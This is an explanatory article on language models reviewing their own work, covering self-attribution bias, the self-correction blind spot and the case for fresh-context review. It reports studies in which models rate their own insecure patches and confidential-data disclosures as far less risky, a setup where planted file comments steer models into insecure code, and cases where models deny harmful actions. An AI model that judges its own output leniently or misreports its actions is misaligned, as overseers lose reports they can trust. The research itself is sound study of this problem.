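# Self-evaluation by AI systems and the case for a fresh context at each review stage

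## What it means for a model to review its own work

In the study of large language models, self-evaluation means using a model to judge output that the same model produced. Developers often use it. Coding agents (language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands) review their own changes before submitting them, and tool-using assistants rate the risk of the actions they propose. Self-evaluation takes little extra work, and the model already has the requirements in its context, but the practice has a poor reputation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes the familiar pattern in which a model that checks its work in the same session tends to approve it, with some remarks on formatting and few on substance.

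The usual advice is to have the model review the work in a new session, without the conversation that led to it. Anthropic recommends this in the guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, saying that a model in a fresh context "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". That justification combines several claims about how models behave, and some are better supported than others.

### How a model produces text

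A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result. A reply of several hundred words takes at least several hundred of these steps.

The model's weights and its context determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. For a coding agent, this includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands, and its own earlier words. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a "working memory", distinct from the much larger body of training text.

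A model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that divide it into messages, called turns, and label each as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model's role. The assistant label doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the turn. A developer can write an assistant turn by hand and add it to the history, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* demonstrates, and experimenters often do this. The model then continues a conversation containing words it never produced.

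Once the reply is complete, the model retains nothing of the exchange. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the developer's software sends the earlier messages again with the new one at the end. Some services store the history for the developer, but the earlier text still goes in as input, and OpenAI bills for it each time. Product features called "memory" work in much the same way. Anthropic's Claude Code keeps a file of notes from previous sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it into each new context. So a model has no access to a past session unless a person or program supplies its text. A new session may therefore be less fresh than it looks if it includes the author's notes.

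### One function, three reviewers

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a Python function that counts the business days between two dates. Python's `weekday()` method numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so a correct weekend test is `weekday() >= 5`. The agent writes `weekday() >= 6` instead, so the function skips Sundays but counts Saturdays as business days. Song planted this error in a business-day calculator for an experiment on reviewing.

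The rest of this example is invented, but ordinary. Python has a similar method, `isoweekday()`, which numbers the days from 1 to 7, so `>= 6` would be the right weekend check for that method. Suppose the agent confused the two and wrote in its reasoning that Saturday is day 6. It then tested the function on a Sunday, got the right answer, and told the user that the function works for weekends. The user now asks whether the function is correct.

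The function is the artifact, the piece of work under review. The model run that wrote it is the author, and the run that judges it is the reviewer. The information available to the reviewer depends on where the user asks the question.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same context | The request, the reasoning about day 6 (if the software keeps it), the function in an assistant turn, the Sunday trial, the assurance that weekends work | The author's |
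| Fresh context, same model | The function in a user turn, with whatever requirements and evidence the user chooses to add | The author's |
| Fresh context, another model | The same text as in a fresh context with the author's model | Different |

Moving the question to a new session removes the reasoning, puts the function in the user's turn instead of the assistant's, and shrinks the context, by Song's estimate from more than 50,000 tokens to about 5,000. The shorter context can help by itself, because models become less accurate as their context fills, which Anthropic calls "context rot". So if the new session catches the Saturday error, the removal of a bias is only one possible explanation.

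### The argument for a fresh context

Set out as premises, the case for a fresh context runs as follows.

1. When a session reviews its own artifact, the reasoning that produced the artifact is still in the context.
2. That reasoning biases the verdict in the artifact's favour.
3. Removing the reasoning from the context removes the bias.
4. Without the bias, the verdict is more accurate.

Each premise needs its own evidence. It is easy to establish one of them and take the next for granted.

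Premise 1 is an engineering claim, and it holds with a qualification. Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible reply, and providers differ in what they do with it afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, reasoning tokens from o3 and o4-mini were discarded after each turn, and only the inputs and outputs carried over. Anthropic strips earlier reasoning for its older models but keeps it by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards. In a session that strips reasoning, the remark about day 6 would be gone by the time the user asks, but the function and the assurance that weekends work would remain.

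Premise 2 is an empirical claim about bias, and testing it requires comparing how a model responds with and without its earlier words in view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a much simpler task in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion, and asked for a final answer with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". This experiment can't be run on people, because they remember what they said. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the second model gave no opinion, Gemma never changed its answer.

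A model that is usually right should rarely change its answers, so a low rate of change does not by itself show bias. To test for bias, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its first choice with the confidence an ideal reasoner would have given the same information. When the answer was hidden and the advice blank, the two matched almost perfectly. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had learned nothing new. On a trivial task (which of two numbers is even?), the experimenters put the wrong answer into the model's turn. The model abandoned that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it was not simply copying what it saw. This is good evidence that a visible earlier answer inflates confidence, but it concerns bare answers to factual questions,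 with no chain of reasoning in view and no artifact to inspect.

Premise 3 can fail even if premise 2 is true, because deleting text removes only that text's effects. Premise 4 is weak for a different reason, which is that a reviewer can become stricter without getting better at telling sound work from faulty work. The extra answer changes Gemma makes when the answer is hidden include changes from right answers as well as from wrong ones. Anthropic warns in the same guide that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. The new session may also lack information it needs. If the user mentioned early on that the firm works on Saturdays, then `weekday() >= 6` is correct, but only the original session contains that information.

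### What a new session can and cannot remove

The confusion between `weekday()` and `isoweekday()` could affect a review in two ways. The remark that Saturday is day 6 may still be in the context, where the reviewer reads it and relies on it. This effect is context-borne, and deleting the remark removes it. Alternatively, training may have left the model with a general tendency to confuse the two numbering schemes. A new session of the same model, with no remark to mislead it, then makes the same mistake and approves the code. This effect is model-borne, so clearing the context does not remove it. A different model might avoid the mistake if its own training did not leave it with the same confusion.

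Strictly speaking, every effect involves both the weights and the text, since the weights determine how a model responds to any text. The useful test is whether the effect disappears when the text is removed.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) distinguish two biases. Self-attribution bias is judging the same artifact more leniently when the conversation implies that the reviewer produced it. They measure it by changing only the artifact's place in the conversation, which rules out the artifact's style as the explanation. Self-preference bias is favouring one's own output over another model's more than its quality warrants. Earlier work that they cite traces this bias to the text itself: models give higher scores to wording they find predictable, and they find their own wording predictable. A new session changes the artifact's place in the conversation but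 not its wording.

An experimenter who compares same-context review with fresh-context review, using one model throughout, can detect only effects that come from the context. To detect effects that come from the model, the experimenter has to keep the context fresh and change the model.

### Human precedents

The worry about judging one's own work is older than language models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) reviewed decades of psychological research on how people seek and interpret evidence in ways that favor what they already believe. He used the term mostly for "unwitting selectivity", as opposed to the deliberate case-building of a lawyer. One of his examples is Peter Wason's 1960 number task, in which participants saw the triplet 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and tested the guess by proposing other triplets. Someone who guessed "successive even numbers" typically tried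 only more successive even numbers. Every triplet fit the real rule, so the participant never discovered that it was, say, any three numbers in ascending order. The agent that tried its function on a Sunday but never on a Saturday ran the same kind of test.

Choice-supportive memory, which Mather, Shafir and Johnson described in 2000, is closer still to self-review. As Khullar and colleagues summarise it, people remember the options they chose more favourably than those they rejected.

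Institutions have long compensated for such tendencies by having someone else judge the work. Scientific journals send manuscripts to referees who did not do the research, and under blind review they also conceal the authors' names, the referees' names or both. Song bases part of the case for fresh sessions on this precedent, replacing "different person" with "different session". The analogy is weakest at that substitution, because a referee has a different education and different blind spots, while a new session of the same model is more like the original author with no memory of doing the work.

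In models, "confirmation bias" refers to a pattern of behaviour and does not imply a human motive such as pride or the wish to have been right. Even people can show the bias without such a motive. Nickerson distinguishes between people defending a belief they care about and people testing a claim in which they have no stake, and finds the bias well documented in both. The human pattern also fits models only in part. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it would have moved an ideal reasoner's, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. From confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense, we would expect the reverse.

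### Measuring a review

Studies of review score it in a handful of standard ways, and the business-day function is enough to illustrate them. Suppose that the file contains five errors, the Saturday error among them, and that the reviewer reports four problems. Two of the reports match real errors and two are false alarms. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reported, here 2/5 = 0.40. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

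F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. A reviewer that submits fifty reports and finds all five errors has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18. All of these figures depend on what counts as a match. If the reviewer writes that the date handling looks fragile, somebody has to decide whether that counts as finding the Saturday error.

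In other studies, the reviewer gives a score instead of a list. For example, the agent might write the function five times, three times correctly and twice with the Saturday error. On a scale from 0 to 10, the reviewer might rate the correct versions 9, 8 and 6 and the faulty ones 7 and 3. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct version scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. The correct version scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Khullar and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a model's ratings separate code patches that pass their tests from patches that fail.

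AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when a reviewer is equally lenient toward every version. Suppose the user accepts any version scoring 8 or more. Neither faulty version is accepted, so the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong artifacts that a reviewer accepts, is 0 out of 2. If the reviewer adds one point to every score, AUROC is still 0.83, but the faulty version that had 7 now has 8, and the false-acceptance rate rises to 1 out of 2. If the reviewer instead adds two points to the faulty versions only, they score 9 and 5, and AUROC falls to about 0.58.

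## How a model judges work that appears in its own turn

Moving a finished function to a new session also moves it from the assistant's turn to the user's. Khullar and colleagues compared models' ratings of finished work in these two positions. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in both positions and counted how often models corrected them. In both studies, models were generally more critical of text in the user's turn. The effect sizes are hard to compare because rating a finished patch and recovering from a planted mistake are different tasks.

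### One artifact, three prompt formats

Khullar and colleagues used three prompt formats. In the new-context format, their baseline, the user provides the artifact and asks for a rating in a single message. This is in effect a small fresh-context review. In the previous-turn format, the artifact is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user's next message is a request to rate it. In the same-turn format, the user asks for an artifact and a rating together, and the model writes both in one reply. None of the formats includes a long history, so differences between them are unlikely to come from the loss of accuracy that accompanies a full context.

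They also varied who produced the artifact. In the on-policy case, the model judges text it generated. In the off-policy case, it judges text from another model or a person, even if that text appears in its own turn. For example, GPT-5's previous turn can contain a patch that Claude wrote.

The coding tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub software issues with tests that check whether a patch solves them. To get plenty of wrong patches, the experimenters chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve. Each model wrote one patch per issue and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, and the rating was compared with the test results. In a security variant, the experimenters planted comments in the project's files that steered the model towards insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every patch was unsafe and approving one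 was a mistake. The model then rated each patch's risk and decided whether to approve it.

The computer-use tasks concern actions. One off-policy set holds 200 prepared scenarios. Half are scam emails, and the rest are a mixture that includes harmless system notices. In an on-policy set, the model acts as an assistant handling a company's email, may pass confidential documents to outsiders, and then rates the risk of what it did. The experimenters say they tested ten models, but they list eleven. The newest are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

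### How the ratings change

When the model judged code correctness, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 with the patch in a previous turn, and 0.89 with the patch in the same turn. This means that when comparing a failing patch with a passing one, it ranked the failing patch higher about 1% of the time in a new context and about 11% of the time in the same turn.

AUROC fell because the ratings of wrong patches rose more than the ratings of right ones. Equal leniency toward both would have left it unchanged. The maximum rating of 10 may explain some of the difference, since a patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point. The cause hardly matters to a developer who accepts every patch above a threshold, because the wrong patches have moved closer to that threshold either way. This result is also the best evidence so far for premise 4 of the argument for a fresh context, because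 the reviewer in a new context was more accurate as well as stricter.

It is uncertain how far the exact figures generalise, because they describe one reviewer on issues selected to be error-prone. That reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4 according to the paper's text, but GPT-5 rating its own patches according to the caption of the matching plot.

The security task gave the largest practical effect. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own. Individual ratings shifted even more on the email task. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a genuine disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context and at 0 when the disclosure appeared in its own turn. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. The experimenters excluded computer-use cases in which a model denied having taken the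 harmful action or substituted a safer one. Because the model did object in those cases, the remaining sample may overstate the bias that a user would encounter.

The bias also appeared when the experimenters had removed the reasoning behind the artifact from the conversation. According to premise 2 of the argument for a fresh context, the earlier reasoning causes the lenient verdict, but here the artifact's position in the model's own turn was enough to cause it. A reviewer would therefore still be susceptible to this bias in a service that deletes reasoning after each turn.

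### Naming the author makes little difference

Khullar and colleagues found that a model's risk ratings for insecure patches depended more on where the patch appeared than on who was said to have written it. They first showed the patches in a new context and changed only the stated author, telling the model that it had written the patch, that a different model had, or nothing about the author. For any given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. When the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn, the risk ratings dropped well below that range.

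So a user who opens a new session does not need to hide where the code came from. It is unclear whether a sentence such as "a colleague wrote this" would cancel the bias in the original conversation, because the experimenters varied the stated author only in new contexts.

### Tests on other models' work miss most of the effect in code

For the coding tasks, Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches, with each patch shown either in a new context or in the reviewer's own previous turn. The inflation occurred mostly when a model rated its own patches. In the previous-turn format, AUROC was 0.99 for patches by another model and 0.92 for the reviewer's own.

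The effect seems to require both the model's own text and its placement in the assistant turn. Another model's patch gained little from being placed there, and a model's own patch showed no comparable gain in a new context, even though the wording was the same. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model recognises its answer in some way, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

The result exposes a weakness in a common way of testing reviewers. To find out whether self-review works, a developer might collect a few hundred patches with known faults, insert them into the assistant's turn and measure how many the model catches. Most of these patches will come from people or other models, so the test will show almost no loss of accuracy. The developer then sets an approval threshold based on that test, but the deployed agent reviews its own patches less accurately. Only a test on work the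 model has just generated would reveal the problem.

Results outside the coding tasks are less consistent. In the 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, models underrated the risk of actions that appeared in their own turn, although they had produced none of them. Some models also showed an off-policy bias on code risk and on short stories about moral dilemmas. But on essays about ethical questions, seven of ten models were on average harsher on an essay attributed to themselves, by between 0.15 points (GPT-5-mini) and 2.42 points (Gemma 3 27B), while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient. The paper's main text describes self-favouring shifts as more common on essays, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

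### An error planted in either turn

Tsui wanted to separate two reasons why a model might not correct an error: it lacks the knowledge to do so, or it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. The experiment puts the same error in two versions of a conversation. In one, the user's message reads "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." The model replies that this is wrong and gives 2. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3." into the model's turn and lets the model continue. In the published example, the model ends its turn without correcting the error.

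The self-correction blind spot compares the two:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model goes on to reach the right final answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had an accuracy of 65.2% when the faulty solution was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second accuracy to the first, or 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971. A value of 0 means that the turn makes no difference, and 1 means that the model corrects nothing in its own turn.

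The test uses three sets of errors: 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school problems into which GPT-4.1 had introduced a reasoning mistake, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them running in a reasoning mode (four were Qwen3 models with that mode switched off). On logic puzzles and object tracking, the average for four models was 62.8%. Two closed models from Anthropic had smaller blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

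| Model and errors | Correct, error in user's turn | Correct, error in model's turn | Difference in points | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivial | 79.7% | 13.6% | 66.1 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school | 65.2% | 1.9% | 63.3 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder | 18.1% | 2.0% | 16.1 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.0 | 0.572 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, grade-school | 97.4% | 65.5% | 31.9 | 0.328 |
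| Claude Sonnet 4, harder | 87.7% | 57.6% | 30.1 | 0.344 |

Because the measure is a ratio, it can obscure how much a change of turn would help. Llama's blind spot is nearly as large on the harder problems as on the grade-school ones, but moving the error to another turn yields only 16 more correct answers per hundred on the harder problems, compared with 63 on the grade-school ones. The model fails on most of the harder problems whichever turn the error appears in.

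Claude Sonnet 4 has its largest blind spot on the trivial questions, which it can clearly answer. One likely reason is that nobody asks it to check the answer. "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply, and a model would ordinarily stop there. A user who requests a review does ask for a check, so it would be a mistake to read 64.5% as the failure rate of same-context review. The benchmark also can't show how often a model would object to a correct solution, because every planted solution is wrong.

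### The same comparison with a request to check

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a test that more closely resembles review. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's written reasoning, and ended every version of the conversation with the same instruction to audit that reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block marked as system memory. They counted the replies that identified the claim as wrong.

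Models flagged more false claims when the claims were repeated under an outside role. The share flagged rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 of 12 combinations of model and task where the effect was significant. With Claude Sonnet 4 on arithmetic, it rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. Some of the gain might come from repetition alone, since repeating a claim draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which added only 6.7 points, too few to distinguish from chance. They also tested the role label separately from the formatting around it, using Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. The model flagged 16.7% of the false claims in its own reasoning, up to 40% when the claim was repeated in plain brackets or tags, and 70% when it was repeated as system memory. The role label therefore accounts for roughly 30 points of the 53-point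 increase.

Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help. It flagged 3.3% of the false claims with the warning, fewer than with the plain instruction to audit.

Final answers hardly changed in any version, because the models often recalculated the right value without flagging the wrong one. That is good enough for solving an arithmetic problem, but a reviewer that works out the correct weekend test without reporting the error has failed, because `weekday() >= 6` stays in the file.

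Each setting had only thirty problems, and the model had let the error pass in all of them when nobody asked for an audit, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't test a fresh context, because the original claim stays in the reasoning throughout. It does answer the objection that models overlook their errors only because nobody asks them to look.

### Planted errors and natural ones

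The 64.5% figure depends on errors that somebody else chose. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

The blind-spot formula would be useless for these errors. The sample contains only errors that the model failed to correct in its own turn, so its accuracy there is zero by construction. The formula would therefore give 1 for any nonzero accuracy in the user's turn, including Llama 3.1 8B's 0.099 (1 − 0/0.099 = 1).

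The two percentages measure different things. The blind spot is the share of a model's ability to correct errors in the user's turn that it loses when the errors are in its own turn. The figure for natural errors is the share of a model's own uncorrected errors that it corrects when they appear in the user's turn. Llama corrected about 2% of planted grade-school errors in its own turn and 65% in the user's turn. Moving its own natural errors in mathematics to the user's turn raised its correction rate from 0% to about 10%.

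The gap between 65 and 10 comes mostly from the choice of problems. GPT-4.1 planted its mistakes without regard to which problems Llama could solve, and Llama could solve many of them unaided. A sample of natural errors contains only problems that Llama got wrong. Some of those errors may be slips, but others come from missing or incorrect knowledge, and in those cases Llama has no better answer to give in either turn. Problem difficulty explains only a little of the gap, since leaving out the competition-level mathematics raised Llama's figure from 9.9% to just 12.4%.

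Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, because a model that failed again may have lacked the knowledge, or may have had it and again not used it. But the figure may also be too high, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck and the design does not control for that. All three models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might rescue more of its errors or might have few left that it could rescue. Even so, this is the more relevant figure for self-review, where a model reviews its own errors. It suggests that a change of turn would leave most of those errors uncorrected.

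### Explanations and remedies

Tsui's main explanation is training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on example conversations, in which the assistant rarely makes a mistake and then corrects it. In five widely used collections, the median example contained none of the words that usually signal a correction, such as "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two collections generated by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. The comparison makes the evidence for this explanation look slightly stronger than it is, because longer texts have more room for these words.

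A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of going back to correct errors. On the grade-school problems, accuracy with the error in the model's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall made the blind spot look smaller. Had user-turn accuracy stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 0.443 instead of the reported 0.347.

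The next question is what happens inside the model when the same error changes turns. As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. For each planted error, Tsui recorded the activations at the error's last token in both positions, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences:

d = average of (activations with the error in the model's turn − activations with the error in the user's turn)

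The result, d, is the conversational-role direction. If d represents the distinction between the model's words and the user's, subtracting it while the model processes an error in its own turn should make the model treat the error more like a user's. The subtraction partly had this effect. With Llama on grade-school problems, subtracting three times d raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. A direction computed on these problems also worked on the other error sets, except for Qwen2.5 7B on the trivial questions, where the gap was too small to show an effect.

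This evidence is causal, but it covers only two small models, and the intervention closes well under half of Llama's gap to the 65.2% it reached in the user's turn. Larger doses helped in some cases and made things worse in others. Tsui also notes that this design always changes the error's role and position together. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's turn but continues the same reply after an error in its own, so d may encode something of both. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a comparable direction for the user's role, found mainly in Qwen 3.5 9B. Steering along it makes the model behave more like a user, which supports the idea that models represent roles as directions, though the experiments don't test error correction.

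The simplest remedy is to add the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the grade-school problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for errors in the user's turn. "Wait" barely moved the activations along the conversational-role direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism. It prevents the model from stopping, and in ordinary writing it often comes just before a change of mind. All the planted solutions were wrong, so it is unknown how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The method is also hard to use in practice, because with most closed models a developer can't write the start of a reply for the model to continue.

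Chen and colleagues dispute this emphasis on "Wait". They presented the false claim in a user message with and without the word in front, and the plain message did at least as well in 10 of 12 settings. They conclude that the improvement comes from the change of role and that the word is incidental. But they tested "Wait" in the user's turn, where the role had already changed, while Tsui added it to the model's turn and changed nothing else. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that changing the role and adding "Wait" can each help without the other.

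Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in their July preprint, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They describe how a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows or shrinks from one token to the next, and multiply these effects into a single matrix. When this matrix is applied repeatedly, a disturbance eventually dies out if the spectral radius ρ, the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Otherwise it persists. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the strength of the word's effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

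Petrova and Vejsiu's argument is inconsistent, and their account deserves no weight in its present form. Where ρ ≥ 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect at all would pass it. They call the threshold vacuous in that range, which is the only range where their theory allows a blind spot. Their worked example for "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, where by their own theorem there is no blind spot to correct. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% over four models, but their own figures for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. The 64.5% figure is Tsui's average for a different set of fourteen models. Finally, their matrix has no term for the speaker's role, which is the only thing that differs when an experimenter moves the same text between turns.

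Anyone can move the text to the user's turn, but not everyone can retrain a model or alter its activations. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot, because each agent receives the previous one's output as outside input. Song expects the same benefit from a new session but did not measure the blind spot there.

### Whether reasoning helps

The two main studies appear to disagree about reasoning. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of its own insecure code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though in some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that a long reasoning trace makes the exchange less like the model's original output, which would make the judgment more off-policy.

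Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot for errors in their own turn, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they correct more errors there than in the user's turn. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained two Llama models on about 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models they came from. The larger one corrected 91.6% of errors in grade-school math problems when the errors were in its own turn and 88.9% when they were in the user's. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3 32B had an average accuracy of 4.5% with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on.

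The tasks explain much of the disagreement. A model that reworks a grade-school problem will often notice that the planted solution doesn't match the right answer, but a risk rating has no single right answer to find. More reasoning gives the model more room to weigh the code, but also to justify it. The errors also have different origins, since one is someone else's arithmetic slip and the other is the model's own compliance with a bad instruction. Finally, giving a larger budget to a model that already reasons differs from training a model to reason or switching its reasoning on. Tsui's results concern whether a model goes back over its earlier work at all, while the budget experiment varies only how long a model that already does so may think.

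Chen and colleagues' results fit this reading, though they vary somewhat between models. On arithmetic, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20B identified 76.7% of the false claims in its own reasoning when told to audit it, and changing the role brought no significant improvement. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 identified all of the false claims in every version. Qwen3 30B, with reasoning switched on, identified only 53.3%, but its rate rose by 30 percentage points when the claim reappeared as system memory.

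For code review, no experiment has yet varied the reasoning budget while a model judges its own patches and checked its verdicts against real tests. Code correctness lies between the two tasks because tests show whether a patch is right, but the reviewer can't simply recompute the answer. Until someone runs that experiment, it is reasonable to use a reasoning model to catch errors that it can recalculate, but not to rely on it for an impartial verdict on its own work.

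### Models released in 2026

Neither of the main results appears to have a published replication on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence is from *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator undermine a research recommendation. Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, each decided whether to uphold or overturn a recommendation and then reviewed their choice. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Recent models therefore do revise their own decisions when asked, sometimes with little net benefit. But these figures compare first choices with reviewed ones, so they don't show whether a model would have judged the same choice differently in a user's message.

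## How errors left in the context steer later reasoning

Khullar et al. and Tsui moved a piece of text from one turn to another, but every version they compared included the text, so their results can't show how well a model would have done without it. If a failed attempt misleads a model whichever turn it appears in, moving it to the user's turn won't help, and the only sure remedy is to leave it out. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on revision, in which a model tries to improve on an earlier answer.

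### Early claims for self-correction

Self-Refine (2023) describes a method in which a single model answers, writes feedback on its answer, uses the feedback to revise it, and repeats. The paper reports gains in mathematics, coding and dialogue, among other tasks. When the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, its coverage of them rose from 44% to 67%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced that gain to the prompts. The prompt for the first draft had not clearly told the model to use every concept, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

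Other studies had reported gains in reasoning, but the software running the loop had the right answers and stopped as soon as the model reached one. A simple formula shows why this matters:

accuracy after revision = p × k + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of answers that are right before revision, k is the share of right answers that stay right, and c is the share of wrong answers that become right. The answer key fixes k at 1, so accuracy can't fall even if the model revises at random. Without the key, revision raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

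Huang and colleagues ran the loop both ways, on grade-school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions that test common sense.

| Model and task | First answer | With answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
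| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

In mathematics, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer. When it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning. How far accuracy fell also depended on the wording of the prompt. After one round, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

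### Training and reasoning models

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the work on self-correction available by mid-2024. They found no major study in which prompting alone produced reliable gains on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks with answers unusually easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Revision worked when the model received reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running its code. It also worked when developers trained models for it, though many of the training sets for feedback had 100,000 examples or more.

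Kamoi and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the feedback, since models revise well once they have reliable information about what is wrong. The title *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* makes the same distinction.

Reasoning models check and backtrack while solving a problem, and they had only small blind spots in Tsui's tests. That result doesn't rule out harm from wrong text, because an error that misleads a model equally whether it appears in the user's turn or its own produces no blind spot. Many of the test problems were also easy for these models, so harm could still appear on problems near the limit of their ability.

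### What a wrong draft does to the next attempt

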